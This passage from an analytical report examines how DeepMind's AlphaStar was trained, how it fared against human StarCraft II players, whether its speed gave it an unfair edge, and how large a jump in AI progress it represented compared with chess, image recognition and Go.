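| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | A 25% chance each time it saves a copy |

Main agents played 35% of their games against the current main agents and 50% against past players chosen by the priority formula. They played the remaining 15% against past main exploiters and old main agents they could no longer beat, which countered forgetting. One main agent for each race became the final AlphaStar.

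A main exploiter only has to beat the current main agents. It can use a risky trick that would fail against anyone else, and the main agents then have to learn to stop it. A main exploiter that wins less than 20% of its games first practises against older, weaker copies of the main agents. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can handle. Both types save a copy to the league when they beat all their targets in more than 70% of games, or when their time runs out. By the end, the league contained almost 900 saved players.

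Han and colleagues calculated from DeepMind's figures that main exploiters restarted about once a day and league exploiters about every two days. They also noticed that the league exploiters kept improving despite the restarts, so a fresh imitation network could apparently become a serious opponent for long-trained main agents within days.

The league seems to have kept the main agents from cycling through the same strategies. Of the roughly three million rock-paper-scissors cycles among the saved players, only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Main agents were a minority of the league, which explains some of this difference but not all of it.

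Tencent's experience suggests that the method depends on scale. Han and colleagues first copied DeepMind's league for Zerg, generating games at 1/73 of DeepMind's speed. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks. They got further by supplying more human knowledge. They started exploiters from networks tuned to six strategies or units, and wrote rules by hand about which units counter which. After 57 days of training, their program won 11 of 12 games against two Grandmaster players, though it played without AlphaStar's camera restriction.

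### What happened when parts were removed

Vinyals and colleagues ran ablations, experiments in which they changed or removed each part to test its contribution. To save time, they used only Protoss mirror matches on one map and left out exploiters unless they were testing them. Ratings are on an internal Elo scale where a bot that never acts is rated zero.

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
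| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from an imitation start | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for straying from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, plus plans (z) from human games | 1,540 |

The built-in Very Easy AI was rated 418 and the Elite AI 603. Without human data, AlphaStar ended up well below the Very Easy AI, so the reinforcement learning later used to beat professionals achieved almost nothing on its own. Starting from human play left the agent only 84 points above pure imitation. Adding the penalty for straying from human play raised it another 380 points, so most of the benefit of reinforcement learning depended on keeping the agent close to human play.

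The Elo gaps are better for ranking the setups than for predicting results. By the rating formula, the imitation network should beat the Elite AI in about 70% of games, but DeepMind's imitation networks won at least 87%.

These runs were also short, stopping at 10 billion steps. That is a little over two days at the speed of the main training, or about a twentieth of the full 44-day run. DeepMind thought there was "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without prior knowledge, but the experiment didn't test much longer training, which might have improved an agent without human data.

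Learning from scratch has since worked in a simpler strategy game. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent with no human games, no league and only wins and losses as reward. After a week of training on four graphics processors, it beat the game's two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Like StarCraft, Generals.io has fog of war and an economy, but a player has fewer than 5,000 possible moves per turn. Even so, untrained agents almost never found the enemy base, so the researchers started the two bases a few squares apart and gradually increased the distance. This got the agent to a point where it could learn from wins and losses, which is one of the things human replays did for AlphaStar.

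The tests of opponent selection give a milder picture of self-play than the rock-paper-scissors story suggests:

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half harder past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

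Plain self-play was almost as strong on average as the best mixture, but it had weaknesses that its rating didn't show. Its win rate against the past version it did worst against averaged only 46% over training. All four setups started from human play and kept the penalty, which may also have limited the forgetting.

Adding main exploiters raised the main agents from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised them to 1,824. Together, the exploiters added 284 points, a substantial gain but much less than the nearly 1,400 points from human data.

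DeepMind also varied the interface. An imitation network with the camera restriction won 87% of its games against the Elite AI, compared with 96% without it. Cutting the limit on AlphaStar's action rate to a quarter lowered its Elo from 1,540 to 1,419, and cutting it to a tenth lowered the Elo to 1,145. Surprisingly, doubling or removing the limit also lowered the Elo, to 1,411 and 1,392 respectively. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that faster agents may have spent their training refining unit control instead of learning varied strategies.

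### The climb during training

The 2018 version used a looser league, in which new agents branched off from existing ones and each had its own goal, such as beating one particular rival or building more of a certain unit. In DeepMind's published chart of estimated MMR over 14 days of training, the imitation networks start at around 3,000 and the best agents finish at nearly 7,000. The chart places the win over TLO at about 5,500, around day nine, and the win over MaNa close to the end. Each agent played up to 200 years' worth of StarCraft in those two weeks.

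By the MMR formula, an average gain of about 286 points a day means that each day's best agent would beat the previous day's about 69% of the time. It would beat the best agent from two days earlier 84% of the time, and would almost never lose to the one from a week earlier.

The style of play also changed during training. Early agents favoured risky rushes, for example with invisible soldiers called Dark Templar. Later ones built extra workers to strengthen their economy, or sacrificed two flying units to disrupt the opponent's mining.

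The ratings are internal estimates, so the top of the curve is less certain than its general shape. An agent using the camera was also rated above 7,000 on DeepMind's internal leaderboard, yet MaNa beat a camera prototype that had trained for seven days. One game is weak evidence, but strength against other AlphaStar agents may not carry over fully to games against people.

The 2019 version trained for 44 days, and its main agents improved steadily for all three races. They also beat a growing share of 17 test strategies that they had not trained against. No version stayed on top for long. For example, one main agent saved on day 20 was among the hardest players to exploit for five days, but newer ones then dominated it completely. On the ladder, AlphaStar rose from the top 16% of players after imitation to the top 0.5% after 27 days in the league, and finished in the top 0.2%.

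AlphaStar's rise looked gradual to its developers. DeepMind saved a new copy of each main agent about twice a day, and each copy was usually a little better than the last. Outsiders had seen the 2017 agents fail against the easiest built-in opponent, and next saw a program that had beaten two professionals 10–0. If DeepMind had put each day's best agent on the ladder in December 2018, the public would have watched a continuous but extremely fast climb, with only about nine days between the level of a decent amateur and a win over TLO.

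The training curve also covers only part of AlphaStar's development. It begins after imitation, so it leaves out the lower part of the human range, as well as the months of design work before the run, when progress may have been much less smooth. The architecture tests show that a few changes to the network could take it from never beating the Elite AI to beating it in most games, but they don't show when DeepMind made each change.

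## AlphaStar's results against people and the effect of its speed

AlphaStar played people in two sets of games under very different rules. It won matches 5–0 in the first set and earned a Grandmaster rating in the second, but no version of the program achieved both.

| | December 2018 | Summer 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Protoss against Protoss | All three, against all three |
| Maps | One | Four |
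| View | Whole map, apart from the fog of war | Camera |
| Opponents | Two professionals | Ladder players who had opted in |
| Did opponents know? | Yes | No |
| Result | 10 wins in 10 games | Ratings from 5,835 to 6,275 |

### The matches against TLO and MaNa

TLO normally plays Zerg but had to play Protoss in the match. DeepMind described him as a Grandmaster-level Protoss player, so he was still a very strong opponent. MaNa specialises in Protoss, and DeepMind placed him among the ten strongest Protoss players, so the win over him is much stronger evidence of AlphaStar's skill.

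AlphaStar had also improved between the matches. Korzekwa worked out from DeepMind's published training data that the agents TLO faced had lost 94% of their training games against the agents MaNa faced a week later.

Both players met a different agent in every game. This helped AlphaStar in a short match, because a weakness MaNa noticed in one game might not exist in the next. MaNa said afterwards that he realised how much his play depends on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions.

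Five games is a small sample. A program with only a 55% chance of winning each game would still win five in a row about one time in 20. The result is good evidence that AlphaStar was at least MaNa's equal under those conditions, but it doesn't show how much stronger it was.

In the live game of January 2019, MaNa faced the camera prototype. He kept flying a transport with powerful ground units to the edge of AlphaStar's base. Each time, AlphaStar brought its whole army home, then sent it out again when the transport left. AlphaStar chased the transport with oracles, which cannot shoot at flying units, although a single phoenix, a Protoss fighter, could have dealt with it. Meanwhile, MaNa built the army that won him the game.

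Korzekwa considers three explanations for the loss: the camera made the game harder, the agent needed more training, or all the agents had such flaws and MaNa had finally found one. He leans towards the first two because the camera agent seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map and had trained for only about as long as the agents that played TLO. But he can't dismiss the third, because agents learn to counter only the tactics that other agents use against them, and nobody outside DeepMind could tell whether any agent had tried MaNa's.

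### Did AlphaStar win by being faster?

DeepMind argued that AlphaStar won through better decisions, not because of its click rate, reaction time or view of the map. In the ten games, AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and it took an average of 350 milliseconds to react. It also shifted its attention between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, much like the two players.

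The averages were a poor basis for this conclusion. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note explaining that rapid-fire keys had inflated TLO's figure. It also acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

DeepMind limited AlphaStar to 300 actions over a full minute but allowed bursts at a rate of 600 a minute over any five seconds. An agent could therefore act slowly while it built its base, then issue 50 commands in five seconds of fighting.

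Korzekwa's analysis of MaNa's second game shows that APM totals can mislead. MaNa was faster on average (270 APM against 180) and at his five-second peak (615 against 495). But he reached that peak early in the game, while switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either a new order. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, as it picked out vulnerable enemies and used a special ability to lift others off the ground. When Korzekwa added pointless clicks to his own play against the built-in AI, his APM rose from 50 to 130, but he did about as well as before.

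A fair comparison required knowing how fast people act in combat. Korzekwa asked StarCraft players on Reddit to name exceptionally fast professionals, found 51 tournament replays that included them, and used 15. He recorded each player's three highest APM peaks, measured over five seconds, and added a few five-second stretches of fighting. Then he watched each stretch to judge whether the player was mainly fighting.

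Outside combat, the professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM. In combat, their peaks were usually between 200 and 350, with some much higher. The highest peaks seemed to include repeated clicks or orders to production buildings, which are far easier than controlling a battle. For example, a Zerg player can hold down one key to turn a whole group of larvae into soldiers. Excluding such commands, Korzekwa could not confidently say that anyone exceeded 400 to 450 APM in combat.

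AlphaStar exceeded 400 actions per minute (APM) in combat for five seconds on 14 occasions, and exceeded 500 on six. Its combat peak was close to 500 APM or higher in every win over MaNa. One professional in the sample won a game with a combat peak of only 215.

Korzekwa acknowledges that a few Reddit users and friends influenced which players he studied, that he is not an expert at the game, and that he had to decide for himself what counted as combat. He also notes that his software could misplace events by a few seconds, a serious error when each measurement covers only five. A larger sample might well turn up faster human fighting, so 450 is not a firm human limit. But AlphaStar's bursts were much faster than typical professional ones, and DeepMind's own note supports this.

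*Did AlphaStar just click faster*, an online summary of an essay by Aleksi Pietikäinen, gives higher figures than Korzekwa's, with more than 1,000 APM for five-second periods and more than 1,500 for fractions of a second. Figures from different counters can't be compared directly, and Blizzard's in-game counter counts some commands more than once, which may explain part of the difference.

APM also doesn't measure precision. AlphaStar had no mouse, so it could not misclick. To pull three damaged soldiers out of a crowd, a person has to find and click each one, while AlphaStar could select all three in a single command.

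This mattered most in a game where MaNa had built many immortals. Immortals normally beat stalkers, the ranged Protoss walkers that AlphaStar preferred, but AlphaStar attacked from several directions at once and teleported damaged stalkers out of range one by one. AlphaStar could see the whole map, which made this much easier because it could control each group without looking away from the others. MaNa later called unit control the best part of AlphaStar's play and thought it had won the match through its mechanics.

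DeepMind's main evidence against this view was the camera agent's high internal rating. But that rating came from games between AlphaStar agents, all of them fast and precise, so it can't measure how much speed and precision help against a person.

Some strong players think critics of AlphaStar's speed misunderstand StarCraft. They argue that professionals can press keys much faster than they do in battle, and that working out the next command slows them down. In their view, a program that finds the right order for every unit in a fraction of a second is showing the same skill that separates professionals from amateurs. This is a good reason to count AlphaStar's unit control as real ability, but it doesn't support DeepMind's claim about strategy, since a program with good enough control can win with a mediocre plan. Korzekwa thinks AlphaStar probably won through speed, but that this is harder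 to prove than many critics assumed.

### The limits in 2019

For the ladder, DeepMind consulted professionals and Blizzard staff and tightened the rules in three ways:

- **Actions:** AlphaStar could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. The earlier limit was 50 actions, though DeepMind may not have counted them in the same way.
- **Delays:** About 110 milliseconds passed between an observation and the resulting action. AlphaStar's own waits between observations came on top of this and sometimes lasted several seconds, so it could be late to notice a surprise.
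- **Camera:** AlphaStar no longer saw the whole map in detail, and it could place buildings only within the camera's view.

Vinyals and colleagues compared the final version's APM with that of people in its ladder games. The "peak" columns give the APM that each stayed below 99.9% of the time.

| Race | AlphaStar average | Human average | AlphaStar peak | Human peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 260 | 554 | 789 |
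| Protoss | 205 | 234 | 537 | 907 |
| Zerg | 259 | 317 | 823 | 1,663 |

Like the earlier averages, these figures are flawed because they mix combat with held-down keys and idle clicking. Korzekwa also looked at replays of ladder games that players had identified as AlphaStar's. In those games, its peaks reached only about 380 APM and did not come in combat. He analysed them less carefully than the December matches, but AlphaStar's extreme speed in battle seems to have gone.

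AlphaStar still had some advantages over people. It could select any set of its units anywhere on the map, while people have to assign units to numbered groups in advance. It could aim at places outside the camera's view more accurately than a person can, although its aim within the view was coarser than a person's. It could also, in principle, use all 22 actions allowed in a five-second window within the first second or two.

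Vinyals and colleagues say that AlphaStar didn't seem to exploit its extra selection and targeting abilities, because it had learned its habits from human games. TLO supported them in a statement published with the paper. He found the new version's control "excellent and precise" but not beyond what a person could theoretically achieve. He also noticed that it sometimes missed things when several happened at once. TLO was a consultant and co-author, so his approval is informed but not independent.

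Players who studied the replays were less convinced that AlphaStar played like a person. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that they saw actions that would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a human. AlphaStar also never used numbered groups, and Korzekwa had never heard of anyone playing at a high level without them. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that no idea of fairness is universally accepted for real-time matches between people and computers.

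In DeepMind's training experiments, loosening the action limit did not help AlphaStar, and halving the 2019 limit lowered its rating by only four Elo points. AlphaStar therefore had more speed than it needed to reach that level, which makes it less likely that its ladder results depended on fast clicking.

The finding does not settle the argument about AlphaStar's speed in the December 2018 matches. The runs were short, and the opponents were other AlphaStar agents with the same perfect aim. Extra speed could have been decisive against MaNa even if it was useless against those agents. If faster agents did neglect strategy, as DeepMind suggested, that would also fit the critics' view that speed can replace planning.

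### Results on the ladder

Most players on the European server agreed to take part in the test. Blizzard had changed the official set of seven maps a few weeks earlier, and DeepMind used the four maps kept from the old set instead of retraining AlphaStar.

DeepMind tested the imitation version, a middle version from partway through league training, and the final version. Here are the ratings by race for imitation alone, which average 3,699, and for the final version:

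| Version | Games per race | Protoss | Terran | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30 | 3,607 | 3,947 | 3,544 |
| Final | 30 | 6,275 | 6,048 | 5,835 |

DeepMind planned for the middle version to play 60 games with each race, but after 50 with each, some players noticed three accounts with identical numbers of games. DeepMind ended that test while the ratings were still rising. It then spread the final version's games over several accounts and started it near the middle version's estimated ratings, so that it met strong opponents from the start. Scientific American reports that the final version won 61 of its 90 games.

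Luck alone could move a rating based on 30 games by about 250 points in either direction, according to the rating formula, so the difference between the Protoss and Terran ratings could easily be chance. The 440-point difference between Protoss and Zerg probably reflects a real weakness with Zerg. A difference that large would give the Protoss version about a 78% chance of beating an opponent as strong as the Zerg version. All three ratings were still within the Grandmaster range.

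Blizzard said AlphaStar played anonymously so that the matches would test it against players' usual mix of strategies. The ratings are therefore a fair estimate of how AlphaStar did against opponents who treated it as another person. Anonymity also kept those opponents from looking for mistakes to exploit, as people had long done against StarCraft bots.

### Good execution, poor adaptation

Players who studied the ladder games mostly praised AlphaStar's execution and criticised its strategy. In BBC News' *DeepMind AI achieves Grandmaster status at Starcraft 2*, Joshua "RiSky" Hayward, then the top British player, said that it "often didn't make the most efficient, strategic decisions". He thought it reached a decent level by executing well and doing many things at once. Raza "RazerBlader" Sekha, another leading British professional, recalled a game that AlphaStar lost because it didn't adapt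 to an opponent's odd army, which was made up entirely of aircraft.

Korzekwa found similar lapses in the games that players shared. AlphaStar blocked itself into its own base with buildings, crowded its units into dangerous bottlenecks, and kept using tactics that were failing. In one game, the middle version trapped its own Terran units behind factories. Terran factories can lift off and move, but AlphaStar destroyed one to clear a path, then started rebuilding it in the same place before the units could get out.

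The league is a plausible explanation. A person who sees a strange army can try to work out what would beat it, but AlphaStar needs to have learned a suitable response during training, and it learns to counter only what other agents do. Some experienced viewers thought its Zerg agents relied too heavily on early attacks. If so, the Protoss and Terran agents had little practice against a Zerg player who survives and builds a powerful late army, and viewers thought they were weaker in such games.

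Some critics concluded that AlphaStar was impressive as reinforcement learning but not much of a step towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. They said that it was new for a network to learn anything useful in such a huge game, but that AlphaStar showed no sign of reasoning that "if I do this, my opponent will do that". It had a few solid plans left after training removed the ones that other agents could beat.

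Others replied that this kind of reasoning is just another computation, which a larger network could learn from enough games. DeepMind's Go networks can play at a professional level without searching ahead, even in positions that weren't in their training. AlphaStar's network was small, with 55 million adjustable weights in use during play. On this view, its blunders came from limited size and training, and a larger network trained longer by the same method might avoid them.

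The games don't show which view is right, because the 2019 version would be expected to blunder under either one. The critics' description of its play seems largely right, but AlphaStar did scout for particular enemy buildings early in the game, though less well than it did other things, and during training it got better at playing against test strategies it had never practised against. The further claim that reinforcement learning could not produce better strategic reasoning has much less support.

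Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, told BBC News that techniques like these need massive amounts of data from very stable situations such as games, and that researchers had struggled to use them in the real world. This is a separate objection, which would apply even if AlphaStar played perfectly.

New maps are a small test of how well AlphaStar's skill carries over. In Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Mastered Backgammon, Chess and Go. Now It Takes On StarCraft II*, Churchill, who reviewed the *Nature* paper, points out that AlphaStar has to train on each new map, while people adapt much faster. But DeepMind once accidentally ran the 2018 agents on unfamiliar maps and found that they still played decently, though below their usual level.

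### How strong was it?

Researchers disagreed about how to describe the result. Jon Dodge of Oregon State University told Scientific American that he had not expected AI "to essentially be superhuman in this domain so quickly". Churchill called AlphaStar the strongest AI for any StarCraft game, but said it was "not yet even close" to world champion level. He told Smithsonian magazine that the players it was beating were the equivalent of benchwarmers in professional basketball.

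The ratings fit Churchill's assessment better, though "benchwarmers" may be a little harsh. DeepMind acknowledged to BBC News that about 50 to 100 people on the official servers still outperformed AlphaStar. TLO's rating, about 6,335, was higher than the final version's with any race. By the formula, AlphaStar would beat a player with that rating in about 46% of games as Protoss, 31% as Terran and 19% as Zerg. So the 2019 program was not clearly better than TLO, the weaker of the two professionals the 2018 program had beaten 5–0. Some of the difference is probably because TLO played an unfamiliar race in 2018 and the 2019 program had tighter limits.

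AlphaStar won four of five informal games against Joona "Serral" Sotala, the 2018 world champion, at Blizzard's fan convention in November 2019. Of its four wins, three came with Protoss, its best race, and two were very close. Serral played without a warm-up or his own equipment, which matters a great deal in a game of fast, practised movements. Another player at the same event beat AlphaStar 7–3 and seemed to have worked out its habits by the end. Neither result reliably measures its strength, but together they suggest that it could beat almost anyone in a single game and that a good player could learn to beat it.

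The results support rating AlphaStar at Grandmaster level with all three races, above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server, under limits that removed most of its earlier speed advantage. Nobody has shown that AlphaStar could beat the world's best players under equal conditions, or keep winning once they had practised against it. David Silver, who co-led the project, told BBC News that the lab "may rest at this point", and no formal match against a top player followed.

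## How large the jump was, beside progress in other games and technologies

AlphaStar's ladder ratings show only the level it reached. Measuring the size of its jump also requires knowing how good earlier programs were and how fast they had been improving, and nobody recorded either reliably. Rough estimates suggest that AlphaStar arrived ten to fifty years sooner than it would have at the earlier pace. By AI Impacts' standards, that would be a moderate jump, though the earlier trend is very unclear.

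### The calculation

Written as a formula, the measure that AI Impacts uses is

size in years = (new level − last level) / earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

The subtraction at the end removes the progress that the old trend would have produced anyway, so catching up to that trend doesn't count as a discontinuity. AI Impacts (2019) gives the example of a trend that stands still for a hundred years and then makes all the expected progress at once, which has a discontinuity of zero.

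The earlier rate depends on judgement as well as the formula. The researchers pick a stretch of past data that looks like a straight line or steady percentage growth, then calculate the average rate of progress between its first and last points. They reconsider this choice at each new point, so after several fast years they may treat the faster pace as normal. They call a jump "robust" only if it clearly breaks from an established trend.

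AI Impacts did not include StarCraft among its case studies. The estimate below comes from applying the formula to DeepMind's ratings, with assumptions in place of missing data, so it is much less certain than a published measurement.

### How good were the earlier programs?

The Elite AI never had a ladder rating, but one can be estimated because AlphaStar's imitation agents played both the Elite AI and people. The Protoss imitation agent earned a ladder rating of 3,607 and won 96% of its Protoss-versus-Protoss games against the Elite AI. In the rating formula, a 96% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 1.75 × 568, or about 990 points, which puts the Elite AI near 2,600. The final Protoss agent was rated 6,275, about 3,660 points higher than the Elite AI. Roughly 1,000 of those points came from imitation and the rest from league training.

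A rating of 2,600 fits DeepMind's description of the Elite AI as around gold level. Blizzard aims to put 4% of players in the Master league and 23% in each of Diamond and Platinum. In *Patch 3.4*, Blizzard aimed to make the leagues from Silver to Diamond equal in size, so Gold should run from about the 27th percentile to the 50th. Vinyals and colleagues put 3,500 at the top 22% of players and 3,699 at the top 16%. A bell curve through those two points would place Gold between about 2,250 and 2,800. This is only a loose check because the two points are close together.

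This estimate is still uncertain because, at such lopsided win rates, a small error in the win rate changes the rating a lot. If the imitation agent's true win rate was 98%, the Elite AI's rating drops to about 2,440, and if it was 93%, the rating rises to about 2,770. DeepMind's figures from January 2019 imply an even lower rating. Its first imitation agent won 95% of games against the Elite AI, and DeepMind's chart places that agent at around 3,000, which would put the Elite AI near 2,070.

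More seriously, results against scripted opponents are a poor guide to results against people. TStarBot2, the hand-coded one of Tencent's September 2018 bots, beat the Elite AI in 99% of games. By the rating formula, that would make it about 1,320 points stronger than the Elite AI, with a rating of roughly 3,930, well inside the Diamond league. But Sun and colleagues tested it informally against Platinum and Diamond players, and it won only two of nine games. A program rated 3,930 should have won about seven against opponents averaging 3,500.

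TStarBot1, the learning counterpart to TStarBot2, won two of eleven games against people, who beat it consistently once they noticed that it often attacked early with zerglings. It also did worse than TStarBot2 against the Elite AI, yet it always won when the two bots played each other, because TStarBot2 had no defence against the same early attack. The bots' relative strength therefore depended on how they were compared.

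The games against people are a better starting point, though nine games is a tiny sample. If TStarBot2's opponents averaged 3,500, near the lower end of Diamond, winning two of the nine would put it about 430 points below them, near 3,070. AlphaStar's gain over the best earlier program would then be about 3,200 points instead of 3,660.

### How fast were they improving?

No published series of ratings tracks StarCraft bots against people over the years. Even the ratings of bots against each other came late. Čertický and colleagues report that SSCAIT, the competition that also ran a year-round ladder for bots, added Elo ratings only in about 2017. But there are three rough guides to the earlier rate, each with an obvious weakness:

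- **Games against people.** In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the 2015 bots won 17% of their games against people and the older bots 10%, which makes the newer ones about 190 points stronger by the rating formula. If the older bots were two or three years older on average, that is 60 to 90 points a year. But the sample was small, and mixing novices with experts probably makes the difference look smaller than it was.
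- **Games between bots.** In the same researchers' tournament, a bot won 74% of its games against bots from earlier years, a lead of about 365 points. With an average gap of under two years, that is roughly 200 points a year. But bots often improved against each other in ways that didn't help against people.
- **Chess.** Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for decades. A 50-point lead on the chess scale gives about the same chance of winning as a 100-point lead on StarCraft II's scale. So a rate of 100 points a year amounts to assuming that StarCraft bots improved as fast as chess programs.

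The first two guides come from Brood War, and bots in StarCraft II may not have improved at the same rate. Progress may also have been speeding up just before AlphaStar. Čertický and colleagues write that programmers updated five or six bots a day on the SSCAIT ladder around 2017, compared with at most two a week in 2015. Tencent, a large company, also entered the field in 2018. A rate of 300 points a year is therefore possible for the last year or two, though all three guides suggest a lower rate.

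Here are the sizes of the jump at different assumed rates, taking one year as the time elapsed between the Tencent bots and the final AlphaStar:

| Assumed earlier rate (points a year) | Starting from the Elite AI, 2,610 | Starting from TStarBot2, 3,070 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72 years | 63 years |
| 100 | 36 years | 31 years |
| 200 | 17 years | 15 years |
| 300 | 11 years | 10 years |
| 500 | 6 years | 5 years |

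The size of the jump in years depends far more on how fast earlier bots were improving than on the starting point. Measured from the Elite AI, the jump passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold if bots had been gaining less than about 330 points a year, and the hundred-year threshold only if they had been gaining fewer than 36. The choice of race also matters a little. At 300 points a year, using the final Zerg agent's rating of 5,835 would make the jump just under ten years.

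AlphaStar was probably a moderate discontinuity, but not a robust one, because the evidence on earlier bots is consistent with anything from near stagnation to quick improvement.

### What the number of years means

A jump of 36 years means that hand-written bots, improving at their old rate, would have taken until 2055 to reach Grandmaster level. It isn't an estimate of how long the world would have waited without DeepMind, because someone else would probably have trained a large learning system on StarCraft II within a few years. Tencent's next program was beating Grandmaster players by 2020, though with the help of DeepMind's published method.

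Whether progress looks discontinuous also depends on how often a developer publishes. DeepMind's own daily ratings would show a very steep line with no discontinuity. Some critics think this makes measuring discontinuities nearly useless, because almost any event looks continuous to a researcher with enough archived data. They think a better test is whether a change came faster than the people affected could notice and respond to it. AlphaStar passes that test for StarCraft players, who learned of it only after it had beaten two professionals, but they had no decisions that depended on it.

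How sudden progress looks also depends on the measure. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, notes that a trend which slows down on one measure will speed up on another. Most people watched StarCraft programs play professionals, and those matches hide even large improvements at lower levels. Suppose a program starts at the Elite AI's level and gains 300 points every year. It would take about nine years to have a 5% chance of beating TLO in a single game, and only three more to be his equal. Spectators would see nine years of failure followed by a breakthrough, even though the program had improved at a constant rate.

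AlphaStar's gain in rating points was itself abrupt, so its rise was not only an illusion of this kind. But the illusion helps explain why the rise seemed to start from nothing, when the best bots of 2018 may already have been rated near the middle of the ladder.

### Twenty years, then one

AI Impacts has also published a figure that seems to point the other way. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, estimates that programs took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level, counting from Brood War's release in 1998 to the win over MaNa in December 2018.

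The end date is reasonable, although a table on the page labels the finish "superhuman", which AlphaStar was not. The start date has much weaker support. Korzekwa's impression, from private conversations with people who write StarCraft bots, is that someone could have written a program in 1998 that beat a new player without cheating. The computer opponent that came with the game doesn't show whether this is true, because it could use information that human players don't have. Programmers had no good way to connect bots to the game until 2009, so for about half of the 21 years hardly anyone was trying.

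Progress over the 21 years could be slow on average and still end in a sudden jump. Suppose, for illustration, that a beginner plays at a rating of 1,500. Bots would then have climbed from 1,500 to about 3,070 between 1998 and 2018, a gain of less than 80 points a year. AlphaStar covered the remaining 3,200 points, two thirds of the total gain, in about one more year.

AI Impacts measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate, so the more slowly earlier programs moved through the lower part of the human range, the larger AlphaStar's jump. At just under 80 points a year, the jump equals about 40 years of progress. If the climb began in 2009, the rate was about 175 points a year and the jump equals about 17 years.

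Transatlantic travel is a clear case of the same pattern. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), ships held the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until 1919. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could already fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909, but it couldn't fly far enough to cross an ocean. Aircraft got faster for 16 years without affecting the record. The first aircraft with the range to cross nonstop averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, a jump equal to about 350 years of earlier progress.

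Learning programs in StarCraft resemble those aircraft. In 2017 their skill at small exercises did not help them in a full game, and scripted bots were still the strongest programs. Once a learning program could play a whole game competently, progress was much faster than it had been with scripted bots.

Unlike the first ballistic missile to cross the Atlantic, AlphaStar did not have to start far ahead of its predecessors. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it can't cross the Atlantic unless it travels at around 7,000 knots, and the first one to do so was bound to break the speed record by a huge margin. AlphaStar's Protoss imitation agent, at 3,607, was only about 540 points above the estimate for TStarBot2, which at 100 points a year would be a jump of four or five years. Most of AlphaStar's lead came afterward, in the weeks of league training.

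### Chess, image recognition and Go

Chess has the best long record of computer play, and it shows remarkably smooth progress. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated programs since the 1980s by playing them against each other on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump in the top rating between 1984 and 2018 equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate.

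The largest break was a four-year jump in 2008. That year, a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead, and the association moved some programs to much faster computers. The average program on the list gained 120 points at that time. Other rating lists, which had not changed their hardware, also showed a large jump for Deep Rybka 3, so Grace concludes that the program and the hardware both contributed.

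Grace estimates that chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, with roughly half the gain coming from better hardware. Steady progress at that rate is enough to explain why IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The best programs of 1980 were rated around 2,000, and at 50 points a year they would have reached 2,800, about the champion's rating, in 1996. The two dates are so close partly by luck, since Deep Blue ran on special hardware and isn't part of the Swedish series.

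Progress in StarCraft differed from progress in chess as much in how it was recorded as in its pace. Chess programmers had a common rating list, thousands of games a year and a long line of commercial products, each a little better than the last, so a research team that wanted to beat the world champion could see how far it had to go. StarCraft programmers had competitions between bots and an occasional exhibition match, so a gap between what people had built and what they could build could much more easily go unnoticed.

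A result can be a turning point for a field without being an unusually large jump in measured performance. AlexNet, a neural network that won the ImageNet image-labelling competition in 2012, persuaded much of the field to switch to deep learning. AI Impacts compared its error rate with those of the winners in the previous two years and found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, whether it measured the error directly, on a logarithmic scale or as an inverse. This is weaker evidence than the chess record because two years is a very short trend. Errors had also been falling quickly, so even a big improvement would equal only a few years of progress at that rate.

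Go lies somewhere between chess and StarCraft. A weaker Go player can start with extra stones on the board, and a difference of one amateur rank is worth about one stone. Grace's 2013 report finds that programs gained about a stone a year for three decades, which fits the time they took to cross the human range. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first Go program to 1968 and finds that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. They took at least 30 more years to reach the top of the human range. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the highest-ranked player, in May 2017.

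AI Impacts' case studies of jumps include chess but not Go, so there is no measurement of AlphaGo's jump to compare with AlphaStar's. The older trend of one stone a year suggests a limit on its size. On that trend, AlphaGo would count as a ten-year jump only if it was about eleven stones stronger than the best program of the year before. Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner to 7 dan, about 36 steps, and programs had been moving up them since before 1987. There can't have been many steps left by the time AlphaGo appeared, so its jump was probably less than ten years, even with the much larger hardware it used in its early matches.

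The change after AlphaGo's first successes is easier to see. In October 2017 DeepMind revealed a version that had learned only from self-play and beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. That is a lead of about 360 points on the chess rating scale, a gain that took chess programs seven years. Games between two related programs can exaggerate differences that matter less against people, but five months is still a very short time for such a gain. Go therefore looks more like a case of faster progress than of a single jump. DeepMind stopped working on StarCraft after 2019, so nobody knows whether AlphaStar's successors would have kept up its pace.

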